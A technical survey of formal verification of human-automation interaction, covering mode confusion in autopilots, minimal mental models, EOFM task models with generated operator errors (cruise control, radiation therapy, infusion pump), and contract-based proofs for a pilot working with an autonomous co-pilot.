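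Rushby then let ALT HLD suspend capture instead of cancelling it, and Murφ found a third error, in which the pilot presses the capture button again during ALT CAP to cancel the capture but the aircraft levels off anyway. He made the model ignore the button in ALT CAP, and Murφ found no more errors in the model's seven reachable states. This fix is less convincing than the clean result suggests, because an ignored press also leaves the pilot's belief unchanged in the model, so the pilot has to know that the button did nothing. Rushby thought the best solution was not obvious. Still, each check took about a quarter of a second, so he could quickly try a repair and see what it broke.

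Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding a rule that could flip the pilot's belief at any moment, and Murφ found many errors. He then gave the autopilot a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, and had the pilot read it before every action. He required the pilot's belief to match the autopilot's state only after the pilot's own actions, because this is when the pilot has to predict what will follow. The design passed this check.

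That proof depends on the assumption that the pilot checks the light before doing anything. The captain in the simulator had a similar cue, since one window of the mode display went from "ALT" to blank when capture disarmed, but he would have had only a tenth of a second to read it.

Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and offered it as a demonstration. He also described the work as a search for faults, not a proof that there are none, which allowed him to leave a lot out. His model permits physically impossible sequences, such as an aircraft that arrives at an altitude and then approaches it, but this inaccuracy is safe for properties like this one. If no sequence in the looser model breaks the rule, none in a stricter model will either. If a sequence does break the rule, the analyst can check whether it could really happen.

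### The A320 that climbs when it should descend

Rushby's model contains an autopilot and a pilot but no aircraft. It counts a surprise whenever the pilot's belief differs from the autopilot's state. But pilots can't observe that state directly, and they are surprised when the aircraft does something they did not expect. Bass, Feigh and colleagues, including Rushby, raise this objection to the earlier studies in *Formal Modeling and Analysis for Interactive Hybrid Systems* (2011) and add the aircraft's motion to the model.

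Their example is an older form of speed protection on the Airbus A320. An aircraft descending along a set angle can exceed its maximum safe speed even with the engines at idle. The autopilot then abandons the angle and switches to a mode that gives priority to airspeed. Whether the new mode climbs or descends depends on the target altitude in the control unit. During an approach, crews generally set this to the altitude they would need if they abandoned the landing. If the aircraft is already below that altitude, the autopilot responds to excess speed in a descent by climbing at maximum thrust.

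This happened in September 1994 to Tarom Flight 381, an Airbus A310 with similar protection, on its approach to Paris Orly. The pilots disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic throttle engaged, so the engines stayed at high thrust. They also put the aircraft badly out of trim, apparently by accident, and it pitched violently upwards and stalled. After this and several similar incidents, Airbus changed the protection so that the autopilot stays in its descent mode and adjusts the angle to keep the speed down.

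Whether the mode change happens depends on speed, altitude and flap setting, and an accurate model would describe speed and altitude with differential equations. Exhaustive search can cope with very few of these. Bass and colleagues replaced the equations with rough relations between the present and any later moment. One of them is

if pitch angle > 0, then next altitude > present altitude

which leaves open how much higher the aircraft gets, or how soon. They argue that this is accurate enough for the purpose, because a pilot's own mental simulation of the aircraft is crude as well. A solver that handles real numbers then searches for runs, up to a chosen length, in which the pilot expects to descend and the aircraft climbs.

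Because the relations are this loose, some runs will describe flights that no aircraft could make. The analysts then add constraints until the run becomes believable or disappears. If it becomes believable, they try to reproduce it in an accurate flight simulator. Bolton and colleagues report that the method found the speed protection problem. That problem was already known and Airbus had corrected it, so the result shows that the technique works on a realistic case, but not that it would have warned anybody in 1993.

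### The smallest mental model that works

Checking proposed interfaces one by one may take a long time, and a designer who finds a correct one still doesn't know whether a simpler one exists. Heymann and Degani therefore compute the smallest correct mental models for a given machine.

Their procedure merges states that the operator never needs to tell apart. Two states qualify if they belong to the same speed (or whatever else the operator has to track) and if every event that can happen in both leads to states that also qualify. In practice the program looks for pairs that fail and works backwards from them. In the gearbox:

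- L1 and L3 fail, because pushing the lever up leads to medium from one and to high from the other. L2 and L3 fail for the same reason.
- L1 and L2 both lead to medium, so they look the same at first. But an automatic up-shift takes them to L2 and L3, which have already failed, so L1 and L2 fail too.
- M1 and M2 pass, and so do all pairs among H1, H2 and H3.

This leaves five states: L1, L2, L3, medium and high. The driver has to follow every torque level in low and can ignore them in medium and high. The LOW-1 and LOW-2 design could not work because low needs three parts.

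The result can serve as a specification. The interface has to show every event that moves the operator between these five states, and the manual has to teach the states and the moves between them. The procedure can also shorten the list of signals. In a second example, it reduced an abstract machine with nine states and 25 transitions to a model with five states and 16 transitions. One event never changed the operator's state, so the display could omit it, and two others always had the same effect, so they could share a signal. Heymann and Degani concede that such models are not necessarily intuitive. A machine may also have several smallest models, and the designer then has to choose between them on other grounds.

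Combéfis and Pecheur (2009), in *A Bisimulation-Based Approach to the Analysis of Human-Computer Interaction*, start from what the operator can do, so nobody has to sort the machine's states into classes first. They divide events into *commands*, which the operator gives, *observations*, which the machine produces and the operator notices, and internal changes, which the operator can't see. A mental model allows *full control* if the following holds after every sequence of commands and observations that both the machine and the mental model can go through:

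commands(machine) = commands(mental model)

observations(machine) ⊆ observations(mental model)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. So the operator must know exactly which commands are available and be ready for every possible observation. The operator may also expect observations that never come. Combéfis and Pecheur consider this harmless because the operator does not control observations, and one that never comes is like one that is late. However, a command that the operator wrongly believes to be available would surprise them.

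An operator can have full control without knowing which mode the machine is in. Combéfis and Pecheur define a separate property, that the mode in the mental model always matches the mode of the machine. An analyst can require both properties, and for the gearbox this gives the same five states as before.

They also modelled a household air conditioner from its user manual, using 154 states. The smallest mental model with both properties had 27. The user can ignore the fan speed, the direction of the air and whether the machine is actively cooling, but has to remember the temperature setting. This is because the "up" button is not available at the highest setting in the model, and full control requires the user to know which commands are available. The result depends on this modelling choice. If the modeller instead treats the button as available but without effect, the user no longer needs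 to remember the temperature, and the smallest mental model has even fewer states.

Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2014), in *State Event Models for the Formal Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions*, applied full control to a NASA model of part of a Boeing 777 autopilot. The whole model was too large to analyse, so they took it in pieces. One piece had 7,680 states, and its smallest mental model had 25. (An alternative algorithm, which Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Learning system abstractions for human operators*, compared with the original on several examples, builds the mental model by learning from the system's behaviour. Neither was clearly better.)

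The procedure failed on the airspeed logic, and the run it returned pointed to a potential mode confusion. This kind of failure occurs when the same visible history can leave the machine in states that the operator would have to treat differently. No mental model can then be reliable, so more training would not help the pilot. The designers would have to change the logic or display more information.

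When a smallest adequate model exists, Rushby suggests that a large number of states in it may mean the machine is too complex for people to operate reliably. He also proposes checking a mental model of one aircraft, such as the A320, against the automation of another, such as the A340, to find out what pilots need to relearn when they switch. Even 25 states is a lot to teach at once. *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis* (Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur, 2015) splits full-control models into smaller tasks that an operator can learn one after another, each giving control of part of the system.

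### Do operators have mental models like these?

The design researcher Donald Norman observed that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and unscientific, and that people have difficulty "running" them to predict what will happen. The models have no firm boundaries, so people mix up similar devices, and they leave out a great deal to save mental effort. Bolton and colleagues cite this as a limitation of the whole approach, which needs the mental model to be a well-defined state machine. Such a model is hard to extract from a real operator. Judith Crow and colleagues proposed building it from questionnaires and then refining it into the smallest safe model, but *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still lists extraction as an open challenge.

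Rushby answers that he is looking for designs that invite error, so he needs only a plausible mental model based on the training material, not any particular pilot's. Bass and colleagues add that people can use a machine well only if some simple description of it can guide them, and that training manuals are partly meant to convey that description.

This is a good answer when a check fails. If the model taught in the manual leads a perfect student into an error state, real pilots with worse models are unlikely to be safer. If no correct model exists, as with the 777's airspeed logic, Norman's objection is irrelevant. The answer is much weaker when a check passes. Maudoux, Pecheur and Combéfis, in *Learning Safe Interactions and Full-Control*, describe full-control models as the understanding that perfect operators should reach. Combéfis and colleagues also do not model an operator who gets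 distracted and misses an observation.

The Boeing 737's mode display would probably pass a check of its information content and still mislead pilots. *Explaining Sarter & Woods' Classical Results* (Javaux, 1998) describes how it shows the thrust mode and the pitch mode side by side. If the aircraft is following a programmed vertical path (the VNAV mode) and levels off at an intermediate altitude, the pitch column changes to "ALT HOLD", although VNAV is still engaged. The pilot can distinguish this from a real altitude hold by the thrust column, which reads "FMC SPD" in VNAV and "MCP SPD" in altitude hold. The display would pass the check because it differs between the two modes, but a pilot who wants to know the pitch mode will naturally read the pitch column.

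Javaux, a psychologist at the University of Liège, took up Norman's problem more directly by trying to predict how mental models go wrong. He assumes that training gives pilots a fairly precise model, which then decays as they forget conditions that rarely matter and merge similar rules into one that blurs the differences.

The 737 has several rules that pilots are likely to forget. Pressing the ALT HOLD switch normally engages altitude hold, but the switch does nothing once the aircraft is locked onto the landing beam. The pilot first has to disconnect the autopilot, turn off both flight directors and reconnect the autopilot. When a pilot abandons a take-off above 64 knots, pulling the thrust levers back to idle also disengages the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots it stays engaged, and the levers move forward again if the pilot lets go of them. Pilots usually practise abandoning a take-off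 at high speed, where stopping in time is hardest, so they rarely encounter this exception.

Javaux reports that his predictions agreed strongly with what happens in service. However, he had set out to explain difficulties that Nadine Sarter and David Woods had already documented among 737 pilots, so the agreement is less impressive than a successful forecast would have been. Bass and colleagues nevertheless regard both kinds of decay as validated. They describe how an analyst could take the state machine implied by the training manuals, apply the two simplifications until nothing more changes, and check the result against the real automation. Bass and colleagues had not done this themselves, and the mental models in their earlier studies contained little more than whether the pilot expected the aircraft to climb or descend.

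For the abandoned take-off, the decayed rule would be "levers to idle gives me manual thrust", without the speed condition. A model checker would then return a short run in which the pilot pulls the levers back at 50 knots, believes the automatic throttle is off, and lets go. The manufacturer could remove the exception, and an airline could have crews practise at low speed as well.

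## Adding the operator's tasks and mistakes to the model

A mental model describes what the operator believes about the machine, but not what the operator is trying to do with it. Suppose a car is approaching a traffic light. The brake works at any speed, so a model of the controls satisfies the property "whenever the car is moving, there is some way to stop it". But this property only requires that a safe action exists, and a driver following an ordinary routine may take a different one. The property "the car never passes a red light" is more direct, but if the model lets the driver do anything at any time, it fails for every car because the driver can keep going.

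Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, make the same point about aircraft, where a pilot can always cause a crash. They add that when the model lets the operator do anything, a counterexample gives little idea of what the person was trying to do and may include actions nobody would take. They therefore give the checker a task model, a formal description of the steps an operator takes to reach a goal. Human factors engineers usually write task descriptions when they design procedures and training, so the analyst may already have much of the material.

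### A task as a tree of activities

The Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM) is a language for writing such models. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) defines it precisely enough for a program to translate. An EOFM task starts with an *activity*, which represents a goal. Activities break down into smaller activities and finally into *actions*, such as pressing a key. An activity can have a precondition for starting, a repeat condition for doing it again, and a completion condition that is true when its goal is met.

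One example comes from a patient-controlled analgesia pump, which lets patients give themselves pain medicine within limits that a clinician sets. The nurse enters each number digit by digit. Bolton (2010), in *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods*, models the task like this:

| Activity | Parts | How many, in what order | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
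| Set the dose | change the value; accept the value | both, in this order | starts when the screen asks for the dose; complete when the screen moves on |
| Change the value | change a digit; move to another digit; clear the value | one or more, one at a time | starts and repeats while the displayed value differs from the prescription; complete when they match |
| Move to another digit | press left; press right | exactly one | none |
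| Accept the value | press enter | just this action | none |

The third column contains the ordering rules. EOFM's name for them is "decomposition operators", which has nothing to do with the human operator. Bolton and Bass, in *Model Checking Human-automation Interaction with Enhanced Operator Function Model*, list nine:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ord | all parts, in the listed order |
| and_seq, and_par | all parts, in any order |
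| or_seq, or_par | one or more parts, in any order |
| optor_seq, optor_par | any number of parts, including none, in any order |
| xor | exactly one part |
| sync | all parts at the same moment |

With the ending "seq" the operator does one part at a time, and with "par" the parts may overlap.

To turn the tree into a state machine, EOFM gives every activity one of three execution states: Ready, Executing or Done.

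| Change | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Ready to Executing | the ordering rule allows a start, the precondition is true, and the completion condition is not yet true |
| Ready to Done | the ordering rule allows a start, but the completion condition is already true |
| Executing to Executing | the parts have finished, the repeat condition is true, and the completion condition is not |
| Executing to Done | the parts have finished and the completion condition is true |
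| Done to Ready | the activity above it resets or repeats (an activity at the top of the tree resets by itself) |

If the pump already displays the prescribed dose, for example, "change the value" goes straight from Ready to Done, and the nurse only has to press enter. Actions use the same three states but have no conditions of their own.

A translator converts the tree into the input language of SAL, a set of model-checking tools. SAL then searches this task model together with models of the interface, the automation, the surroundings and the operator's goal, such as the prescription. The task model takes the display and the goal as inputs and produces key presses.

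The ordering rules greatly affect the size of the search. In a benchmark by Bolton and colleagues, a task with 24 actions in a fixed order had 102 states. If the 24 actions can overlap freely, each can be Ready, Executing or Done independently of the others, which gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, combinations. The full model had twice as many states, about 565 billion, but SAL still searched it in 21 seconds.

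### A driver who runs a red light by following the routine

The main example in the same study is a car with a simple cruise control. The car passes through seven positions on its way to a traffic light, and the driver can act once at each. The car can be stopped or moving at a slow, moderate or fast speed. The light is green for four steps, yellow for one and red for three. A ramp joins the road partway along, and another car may be merging there.

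The cruise control holds the speed at which the driver switched it on. Pressing the accelerator takes the car above this speed, and releasing the pedal lets the car slow back to it. The brake or a button switches the cruise control off. No indicator shows whether it is on.

The driver has three tasks. The first is to keep to a desired speed, with or without the cruise control. The second is to make room for merging traffic, by slowing down to let the other car in ahead or speeding up to let it in behind. The third is to respond to the traffic light, which a fast-moving driver may do by releasing the accelerator and rolling to a stop. Two details of these tasks matter. The driver assumes that the cruise control is off if the accelerator is pressed, and a driver who is rolling to a stop brakes at the end only if the car has not just slowed down.

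The safety property is

G ¬(position = intersection ∧ speed ≠ stopped ∧ light = red)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and", so the car must never be at the intersection, moving, while the light is red. SAL found a counterexample:

| Position | Light | Speed | What the driver does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| very very far | green | slow | presses the accelerator to reach the desired moderate speed |
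| very far | green | moderate | switches on the cruise control and releases the accelerator |
| far | green | moderate | changes nothing |
| merging | green | moderate | accelerates to let another car in behind |
| close | yellow | fast | releases the accelerator to roll to a stop |
| very close | red | moderate | changes nothing, because the car has just slowed down |
| at the intersection | red | moderate | |

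(The published description gives the speed at "very close" as slow, but under the model's own rules the car slows only to its cruising speed, which is moderate.)

The driver makes no mistake in this run, in the sense that every action is part of the routine, and the cruise control does what its designers intended. The problem arises when the driver speeds up for the merging car, because pressing the accelerator removes the only sign that the cruise control is on. When the driver releases the pedal, the car slows as if it were starting to roll to a stop, but it is only returning to its cruising speed.

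The modelled driver has no memory and judges everything from what is visible at that moment. Bolton and colleagues point out that a driver who remembered switching on the cruise control would have stopped in time, and the check would have missed the problem. The cruder model was more useful here because some real drivers forget.

They repaired the design by adding a light that shows whether the cruise control is on and changing the driver's tasks to use it. A driver who wants to roll to a stop now looks at the light first and switches the cruise control off if necessary. SAL then proved the property. But the proof depends on the assumption that drivers look at the light, much as Rushby's repaired autopilot depended on a pilot who read a light before every action. This assumption is easy to miss in EOFM because its modeled operators always perceive everything on display. These operators also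 can't interrupt one task for a more urgent one, as a driver might when another car cuts in.

A pass can also be vacuous if the modelled operator gets stuck. A driver whose task never lets the car reach the intersection will never run a red light. Bolton, Jimenez and colleagues, in *Formally Verifying Human-Automation Interaction with Specification Properties Generated from Task Analytic Models*, generate checks for this directly from the task model:

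| Question | Formula given to the checker | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Can this activity ever start? | G ¬(activity = Executing) | fails |
| Can it ever finish? | G ¬(activity = Done) | fails |
| Once started, does it always finish? | G (activity = Executing → F activity ≠ Executing) | passes |
| Does the operator always have a task that can run, now or later? | G ¬F G (no top-level activity is Executing) | passes |

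The first two formulas state the opposite of what the analyst wants, so the analyst hopes for a counterexample, which is a run in which the activity starts or finishes. These checks can also expose problems that nobody thought to specify, since the analyst does not have to foresee a particular accident to discover that a procedure can leave the operator unable to continue.

### Generating mistakes automatically

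The modeled driver in the cruise control study followed the routine perfectly, but real operators make mistakes. Several researchers had added mistakes to task models by hand, which tests only the mistakes the analyst thinks of. Bolton and colleagues instead have the translator add them automatically.

The method uses a classification by the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, who sorted mistakes by what an observer would see. The operator may leave out an action, jump forward or backward in the procedure, repeat an action, or do something that is not in the plan. Hollnagel also lists actions that start or finish too early or too late, but the method leaves these out because the models do not represent time explicitly. It can therefore generate an error of order, such as a nurse pressing enter before changing the dose, but not an error of timing, such as pressing the right key ten seconds late.

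The translator replaces every action in the task with a small group of alternatives. The operator can perform the correct action, omit it, repeat it, or perform any other action the interface offers, either instead of the correct one or in addition to it. These can combine into more complicated mistakes. To swap two neighbouring steps, for example, the operator jumps forward to the second step and then back to the first.

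A counter goes up by one with each mistake, and once it reaches a limit set by the analyst, the operator can only act correctly. Without a limit, the operator could do anything in any order, and the task model would be of little use. If the property passes verification with a limit of two, no two mistakes, anywhere in the task, can violate it.

High limits are expensive. Bolton tested an early version on the smallest possible task, which has a single action, with an interface that offers four:

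| Mistakes allowed | States | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 174 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1,430 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 10,710 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 74,850 | 1.49 |

Each mistake after the first multiplies the number of states by seven or eight. The later version by Bolton and colleagues also grew exponentially. With two actions that could overlap, 16 possible actions and up to eight mistakes, it used up all 16 gigabytes of memory on their computer.

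### A radiation machine that fires too soon

The first application was a radiation therapy machine loosely based on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine treats shallow tissue in electron mode and deeper tissue in X-ray mode. X-ray mode uses a beam current about 100 times greater, and a metal spreader in the beam's path weakens the beam and evens it out. Without the spreader, a beam at X-ray power can deliver a lethal dose.

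The operator presses X or E to choose the mode, checks the treatment data on the screen, and presses enter to confirm or the up key to go back. When the screen shows that the beam is ready, the operator presses B to fire. The property is

G ¬(beam fires ∧ power = X-ray ∧ spreader = out of place)

With an operator who makes no mistakes, Bolton reports, the property passed in under a second, after a search of 1,648 states. With one mistake allowed, SAL took 38 seconds to find this run, in which the patient is due to receive electron treatment:

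| What happens | Power | Spreader |
|---|---|---|
| start | not set | out |
| operator presses X instead of E | X-ray | in |
| operator sees the wrong data and presses up | X-ray | in |
| operator presses E | still X-ray, about to change | out |
| operator confirms the electron data | still X-ray | out |
| screen shows that the beam is ready | still X-ray | out |
| operator presses B | fires at X-ray power | out |

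The operator notices that they pressed the wrong key and corrects the mistake in the way the machine provides. The accident happens because the spreader moves out at once while the beam's power takes time to change, and the screen shows that the beam is ready before the power has finished changing.

Bolton repaired the design by keeping the beam from becoming ready until the power matches the chosen mode. The property then held with up to one operator mistake. Checking it took 42 seconds and covered 45,290 states, about 27 times as many as for an operator who makes no mistakes. This repair is better than the car's indicator light because it doesn't require the operator to notice anything new.

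The analyst can also exclude a particular mistake and run the check again. Bolton did this on the unrepaired machine, excluding only the mistake of pressing X instead of E, and the property held. Pressing X instead of E is therefore the only single mistake in this model that can lead to the accident. A designer can use such a result to decide which errors the machine must tolerate.

The check does not show how often operators press X instead of E. It gives likely and unlikely slips the same weight, so a designer with a dozen counterexamples would have to rank them by other means. In *Novel Developments in Formal Methods for Human Factors Engineering*, Bolton noted in 2017 that formal methods had not previously been used to estimate how likely human errors are. Bolton, Zheng and Kang have since added probabilities to the approach in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous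 human task behavior*.

The fatal sequence also appears in a simpler model, which lets the operator press any key at any time and has only 4,400 states. Bolton concedes that his model is larger, partly because it contains several routes to the same mistake, but argues that it shows where in the task the error occurs. It can also be used to check properties that an unrestricted operator would always break, such as "the patient gets the prescribed treatment". His argument seems right, although for a property about the machine alone, it would make sense to try the unrestricted operator first.

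The Therac-25's fault was well known by then, and the check could find a similar one only because the model included the slow change of power.

### Mistakes that come from lapses of attention

Generating mistakes one key press at a time is a clumsy way to model an operator who loses their place. If a nurse forgets an activity that takes five key presses, the method counts five omissions. A limit on mistakes that is high enough to allow all five also allows many sequences that no lapse would produce.

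Bolton's other method starts from a cause. The psychologist James Reason described slips in which a person fails to notice a relevant condition, or attends to something at the wrong moment. In EOFM, the relevant conditions are already in the task model, so Bolton lets the operator misjudge them. He does this by adding four changes of execution state:

| Erroneous change | What the operator does |
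|---|---|
| Ready to Done, although the activity is not complete | skips the activity |
| Executing to Done, although the activity is not complete | stops too early |
| Executing to Executing, although there is no reason to repeat | does it again |
| Ready to Executing, although the precondition is false or the activity is already complete | does it at the wrong time |

On the analgesia pump, a nurse who doesn't notice that the displayed dose differs from the prescription could skip "change the value" and accept the dose on the screen. This counts as one mistake, however many key presses it leaves out. Limiting the number of lapses again keeps the search finite, and the models grow much more slowly. In a benchmark with a single activity, the number of states rose from 46 with no lapses allowed to 208 with one and 778 with four, an average of 183 more states per lapse.

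The key-by-key method covers mistakes whatever their cause, including accidentally pressing the wrong button. The attention method covers fewer kinds of mistake but can represent an operator skipping a whole step. Ideally, an analyst would run both, though neither covers a nurse who misremembers the prescription, because the modelled operator always knows the goal.

### What the pain pump's model had to leave out

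The radiation machine has five relevant keys and no numbers to enter. Bolton and his supervisor, Ellen Bass, modelled an analgesia pump, the Baxter Ipump, which has eight buttons, a small screen and a security lock. The pump is more complicated than it looks, because the nurse programs it with a series of numbers, some of which limit the values that others can take.

The first model followed the manual and the real device closely. SAL needed more than 24 hours just to convert it to a compact internal form, and then ran out of memory. Bolton and Bass, in *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, describe what they did next. Some changes lost nothing, such as storing 1.5 as the whole number 15, although they made the model harder for a human factors engineer to read. Others removed parts of the pump, and with them parts of the nurse's work:

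| Removed from the model | Tasks that the analysts could no longer check |
|---|---|
| choice of units (ml, mg or µg) | selecting the unit and entering the drug's concentration |
| delivery during priming and the initial dose | clearing air from the tube, and stopping the initial dose |
| lock and security code | unlocking, locking and entering the code |
| screen that goes blank after three seconds, and the alert that follows | responding to the blank screen or the alert |
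| all but a few prescriptions | programming any of the others |

The model could not use cruder descriptions in place of the exact numbers, because the nurse edits them digit by digit. The task was worth modelling because of this detail, but including it made the model too big.

Bolton ran two checks on each version. The first tested whether a nurse could enter a prescription, and was supposed to return a run in which this happens. The second tested a safety property, that the pump never offers patient-controlled doses without a delay between them. When the reduced model was still too large for the safety property, he cut it down again, to a pump that accepts only a dose and a delay. He could then restore a wider choice of values, with 99 doses and five delays.

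| Model | Time to find a run that enters a prescription | Safety property |
|---|---|---|
| full pump, unrestricted operator | no result | no result |
| reduced pump, unrestricted operator | 5.9 hours | ran out of memory |
| basic pump, unrestricted operator | 6 seconds | passed in 129 seconds, 78.8 billion states |
| basic pump, operator following the task model | 57 seconds | passed in 10.6 hours, 1.5 billion states |

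Adding the nurse's task removed 98% of the states, since a nurse who follows a procedure does far fewer things than one who presses keys at random. But the check took almost 300 times as long, perhaps partly because the task model adds 48 variables to track the nurse's progress. Bolton suggests that a task model could be worth including just to save memory, even if nobody is interested in the operator.

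Computers had much less memory in 2010 than they do today, so a model of the same pump might now need fewer cuts. But Bolton and Bass acknowledge that EOFM analyses scale poorly, especially when they include generated mistakes. An aircraft's automation is also far more complicated than a pump.

The proof covers only the basic pump that remained after the model was reduced, not the Ipump itself, and Bolton did not set out to certify the real device. Trouble seems likely in some of the parts that were left out. For example, a nurse called away while programming the pump may return to a blank screen or an alert, and the reduced model includes neither.

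The checks in the table found no problem with the way nurses and the pump work together. Bolton later checked the basic pump again using the attention method. He cut the prescriptions to two doses and two delays so that the check could include one lapse, reasoning that he now needed to find out when a nurse might slip rather than whether every dose could be entered. This check found a failure that the earlier ones had not, and he proposed an interface change to prevent it.

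## The assured-interface approach: proving properties of a pilot and an autonomous co-pilot

The pain pump responds to a nurse's key presses. An autonomous co-pilot also detects problems, recommends responses and waits for an answer, so the analyst must describe two parties that react to each other. Modelling both in full would risk the state explosion that made the first model of the pump unworkable. The AHMIIAS team instead specified what the pilot and co-pilot must each do, and proved safety properties of the pair from those specifications.

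The project was one of three that NASA funded to study new divisions of work between people and machines in aviation, according to Neogi and colleagues, and Jennifer Davis of Collins Aerospace led it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues organise the work into four phases:

1. **Requirements.** The team writes scenarios, decides who does what in them, and derives requirements for the co-pilot.
2. **Design and analysis.** The team builds a model of the whole system, assigns requirements to the pilot and the co-pilot, and proves the safety properties from these requirements.
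3. **Implementation.** Programmers write the co-pilot in Soar, a rule-based cognitive architecture, and connect it to a flight simulator.
4. **Testing and formal verification.** The team runs the scenarios in the simulator and uses the model checker nuXmv to check the co-pilot's program.

The proofs about the team come in the second phase, so in principle they can expose a bad division of work before anyone has written the co-pilot's program.

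### Two flights in an air taxi

The case study is an air taxi that carries passengers between the countryside and a city centre. The aircraft, an AW609 with an airline-qualified pilot aboard, is a tiltrotor that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. It has three sources of position data: GPS, Lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's movements.

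In the first scenario, tall buildings interfere with the GPS signal. The co-pilot detects that the GPS position differs from the Lidar and IMU positions, computes the correct position from those two, and alerts the pilot that GPS is unreliable. The pilot accepts or rejects this assessment.

In the second, a damaged vehicle is blocking the landing pad. The pilot sees it and calls for an aborted landing, which brings up a checklist. The co-pilot reminds the pilot about the GPS problem, calculates routes to other landing sites, and presents the best one with the reasons for choosing it. The pilot can accept it or ask for alternatives.

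Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose these scenarios so that the co-pilot detects the problem first in one and the pilot does in the other. The pilot makes the final decision in both.

### Rules borrowed from two-pilot crews

The team decided how pilot and co-pilot should interact by using crew resource management (CRM), the training in communication, leadership and decision-making that the law requires for airline crews. *Whither CRM?* (Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2026) traces CRM to a 1979 NASA workshop, held after a series of accidents to which authoritarian captains had contributed.

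AHMIIAS takes two practices from CRM. A crew member who passes on information waits for the recipient to acknowledge it, and the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision.

Requirements follow fairly directly from these. The co-pilot can detect an unreliable sensor, so it must inform the pilot, who must be able to decide whether to keep using the sensor. The interface therefore needs to carry a message from the co-pilot and an answer, Agree or Disagree, from the pilot. The co-pilot must wait for the answer before changing sensors. If the pilot disagrees, the aircraft must keep using the current sensor.

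Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit CRM training with making aviation safer, but the evidence for this is thin. Pollitt and colleagues cite two large reviews, which also covered other fields. Trainees liked the training and reported better attitudes and behaviour, but the reviewers could not determine whether the trainees' organisations became safer. Designers also cannot assume that rules for two people will suit a person and a machine. Neogi and colleagues quote a warning that this "will not be a one-to-one transfer of knowledge". In a survey that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite, most pilots agreed that automation should follow CRM rules. This suggests that pilots would accept such a co-pilot, but not that it would be safe.

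CRM began as a response to captains who did not listen, and AHMIIAS addresses only part of that problem. Pollitt and colleagues describe research in which many first officers hesitated to speak up to their captains. This hesitation does not arise with an autonomous co-pilot, but a captain can still dismiss its reports, and the requirements give the captain the authority to do so.

### Proving the whole from its parts

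A contract is a component's stated guarantee, which holds as long as its stated assumptions about its surroundings hold. Simplified contracts for the two members of this crew might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Co-pilot | the pilot's answer is Agree, Disagree or nothing | it changes the sensor in use only if the pilot agrees that the sensor is unreliable |
| Pilot | the co-pilot reports each sensor as reliable or unreliable | the pilot answers every report of an unreliable sensor |

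A proof from contracts has two parts. The analyst first shows that each component's assumptions are true in this system, because other components guarantee them or because they are among the assumptions about the system's surroundings. The analyst then shows that the guarantees together imply the property wanted for the team:

(pilot's guarantee ∧ co-pilot's guarantee ∧ sensors' guarantees) → team property

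This is called compositional proof. It greatly reduces searching because the prover uses only the contracts above, which mention just a few reports and answers, and not the internal details of the components. A co-pilot program with a million states and a detailed pilot model with a thousand could together have a billion.

The pilot's answer at each step depends on what the co-pilot reported one step earlier, so the reasoning is not circular even though the pilot and co-pilot react to each other. If both have kept their guarantees so far, the prover can work out what may happen at the next step, and it repeats this step by step from the start of the flight.

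The disadvantage is that the prover can use only what the contracts state. If a contract omits some useful behavior of a component, the proof may fail even though the real system is safe, and the analyst then has to strengthen the guarantee. Engineers can check a program's stronger guarantee against its code, but strengthening the pilot's guarantee means assuming more about how a person will behave.

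Collins Aerospace (2025) presents AGREE-Dog, an AI assistant that proposes repairs to models that fail their checks, and reports that it shortens a round of validation from days or weeks to minutes or hours. A person stays involved, which matters because the easiest way to repair a model of a crew will sometimes be to assume a better pilot. The temptation to do so may grow as repairs become easier.

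### The pilot as a component

The team modelled the system in AADL, the Architecture Analysis and Design Language. Larson and Ahmad (2025), in *Formalization of the AADL Run-Time Services with Time*, describe it as a language for designing software-controlled machines, standardised by the engineering body SAE International. An AADL model lists a system's components and the information that passes between them. The components in the team's model are the pilot, the co-pilot, the three position sensors, and a weight-on-wheels sensor, which shows when the aircraft has landed and it is too late to abort.

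The contracts are written in AGREE, a tool that works with AADL models. AGREE tries to prove properties of one layer of a system from the properties of the components below it (Loonwerks, *Assume-Guarantee REasoning Environment (AGREE)*). To do this, it translates the model into the Lustre language and passes it to a model checker and a solver for logic and arithmetic.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can place requirements on a human, and they put "requirements" in quotation marks when writing about the pilot. A guarantee for the pilot is an assumption about what the pilot will do, which lets them reason about the team. AGREE still handles it like a guarantee about the co-pilot.

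According to Neogi and colleagues, keeping requirements and assumptions in one model helped the specialists catch conflicts and explore the effects of changing someone's role. But in the slides for their paper, they warn that relying on a model as the only source of truth can cause failures in several places at once. If a sensor reading is defined wrongly in the model, the display, the co-pilot and the training may all repeat the mistake.

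AGREE can also run a realizability check, which tests whether a single component always has some way to satisfy all of its requirements, whatever inputs it receives. For example, if one requirement says the pilot must answer every alert by pressing a button, and another says the pilot must press no buttons below 50 feet, the pilot can't satisfy both when an alert occurs at 40 feet. Without the check, the team proof could be vacuous, because no run of the model could continue past such an alert.

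The check covers logical consistency but not human ability. A requirement that the pilot respond within a millisecond would pass, because it does not contradict anything else in the model.

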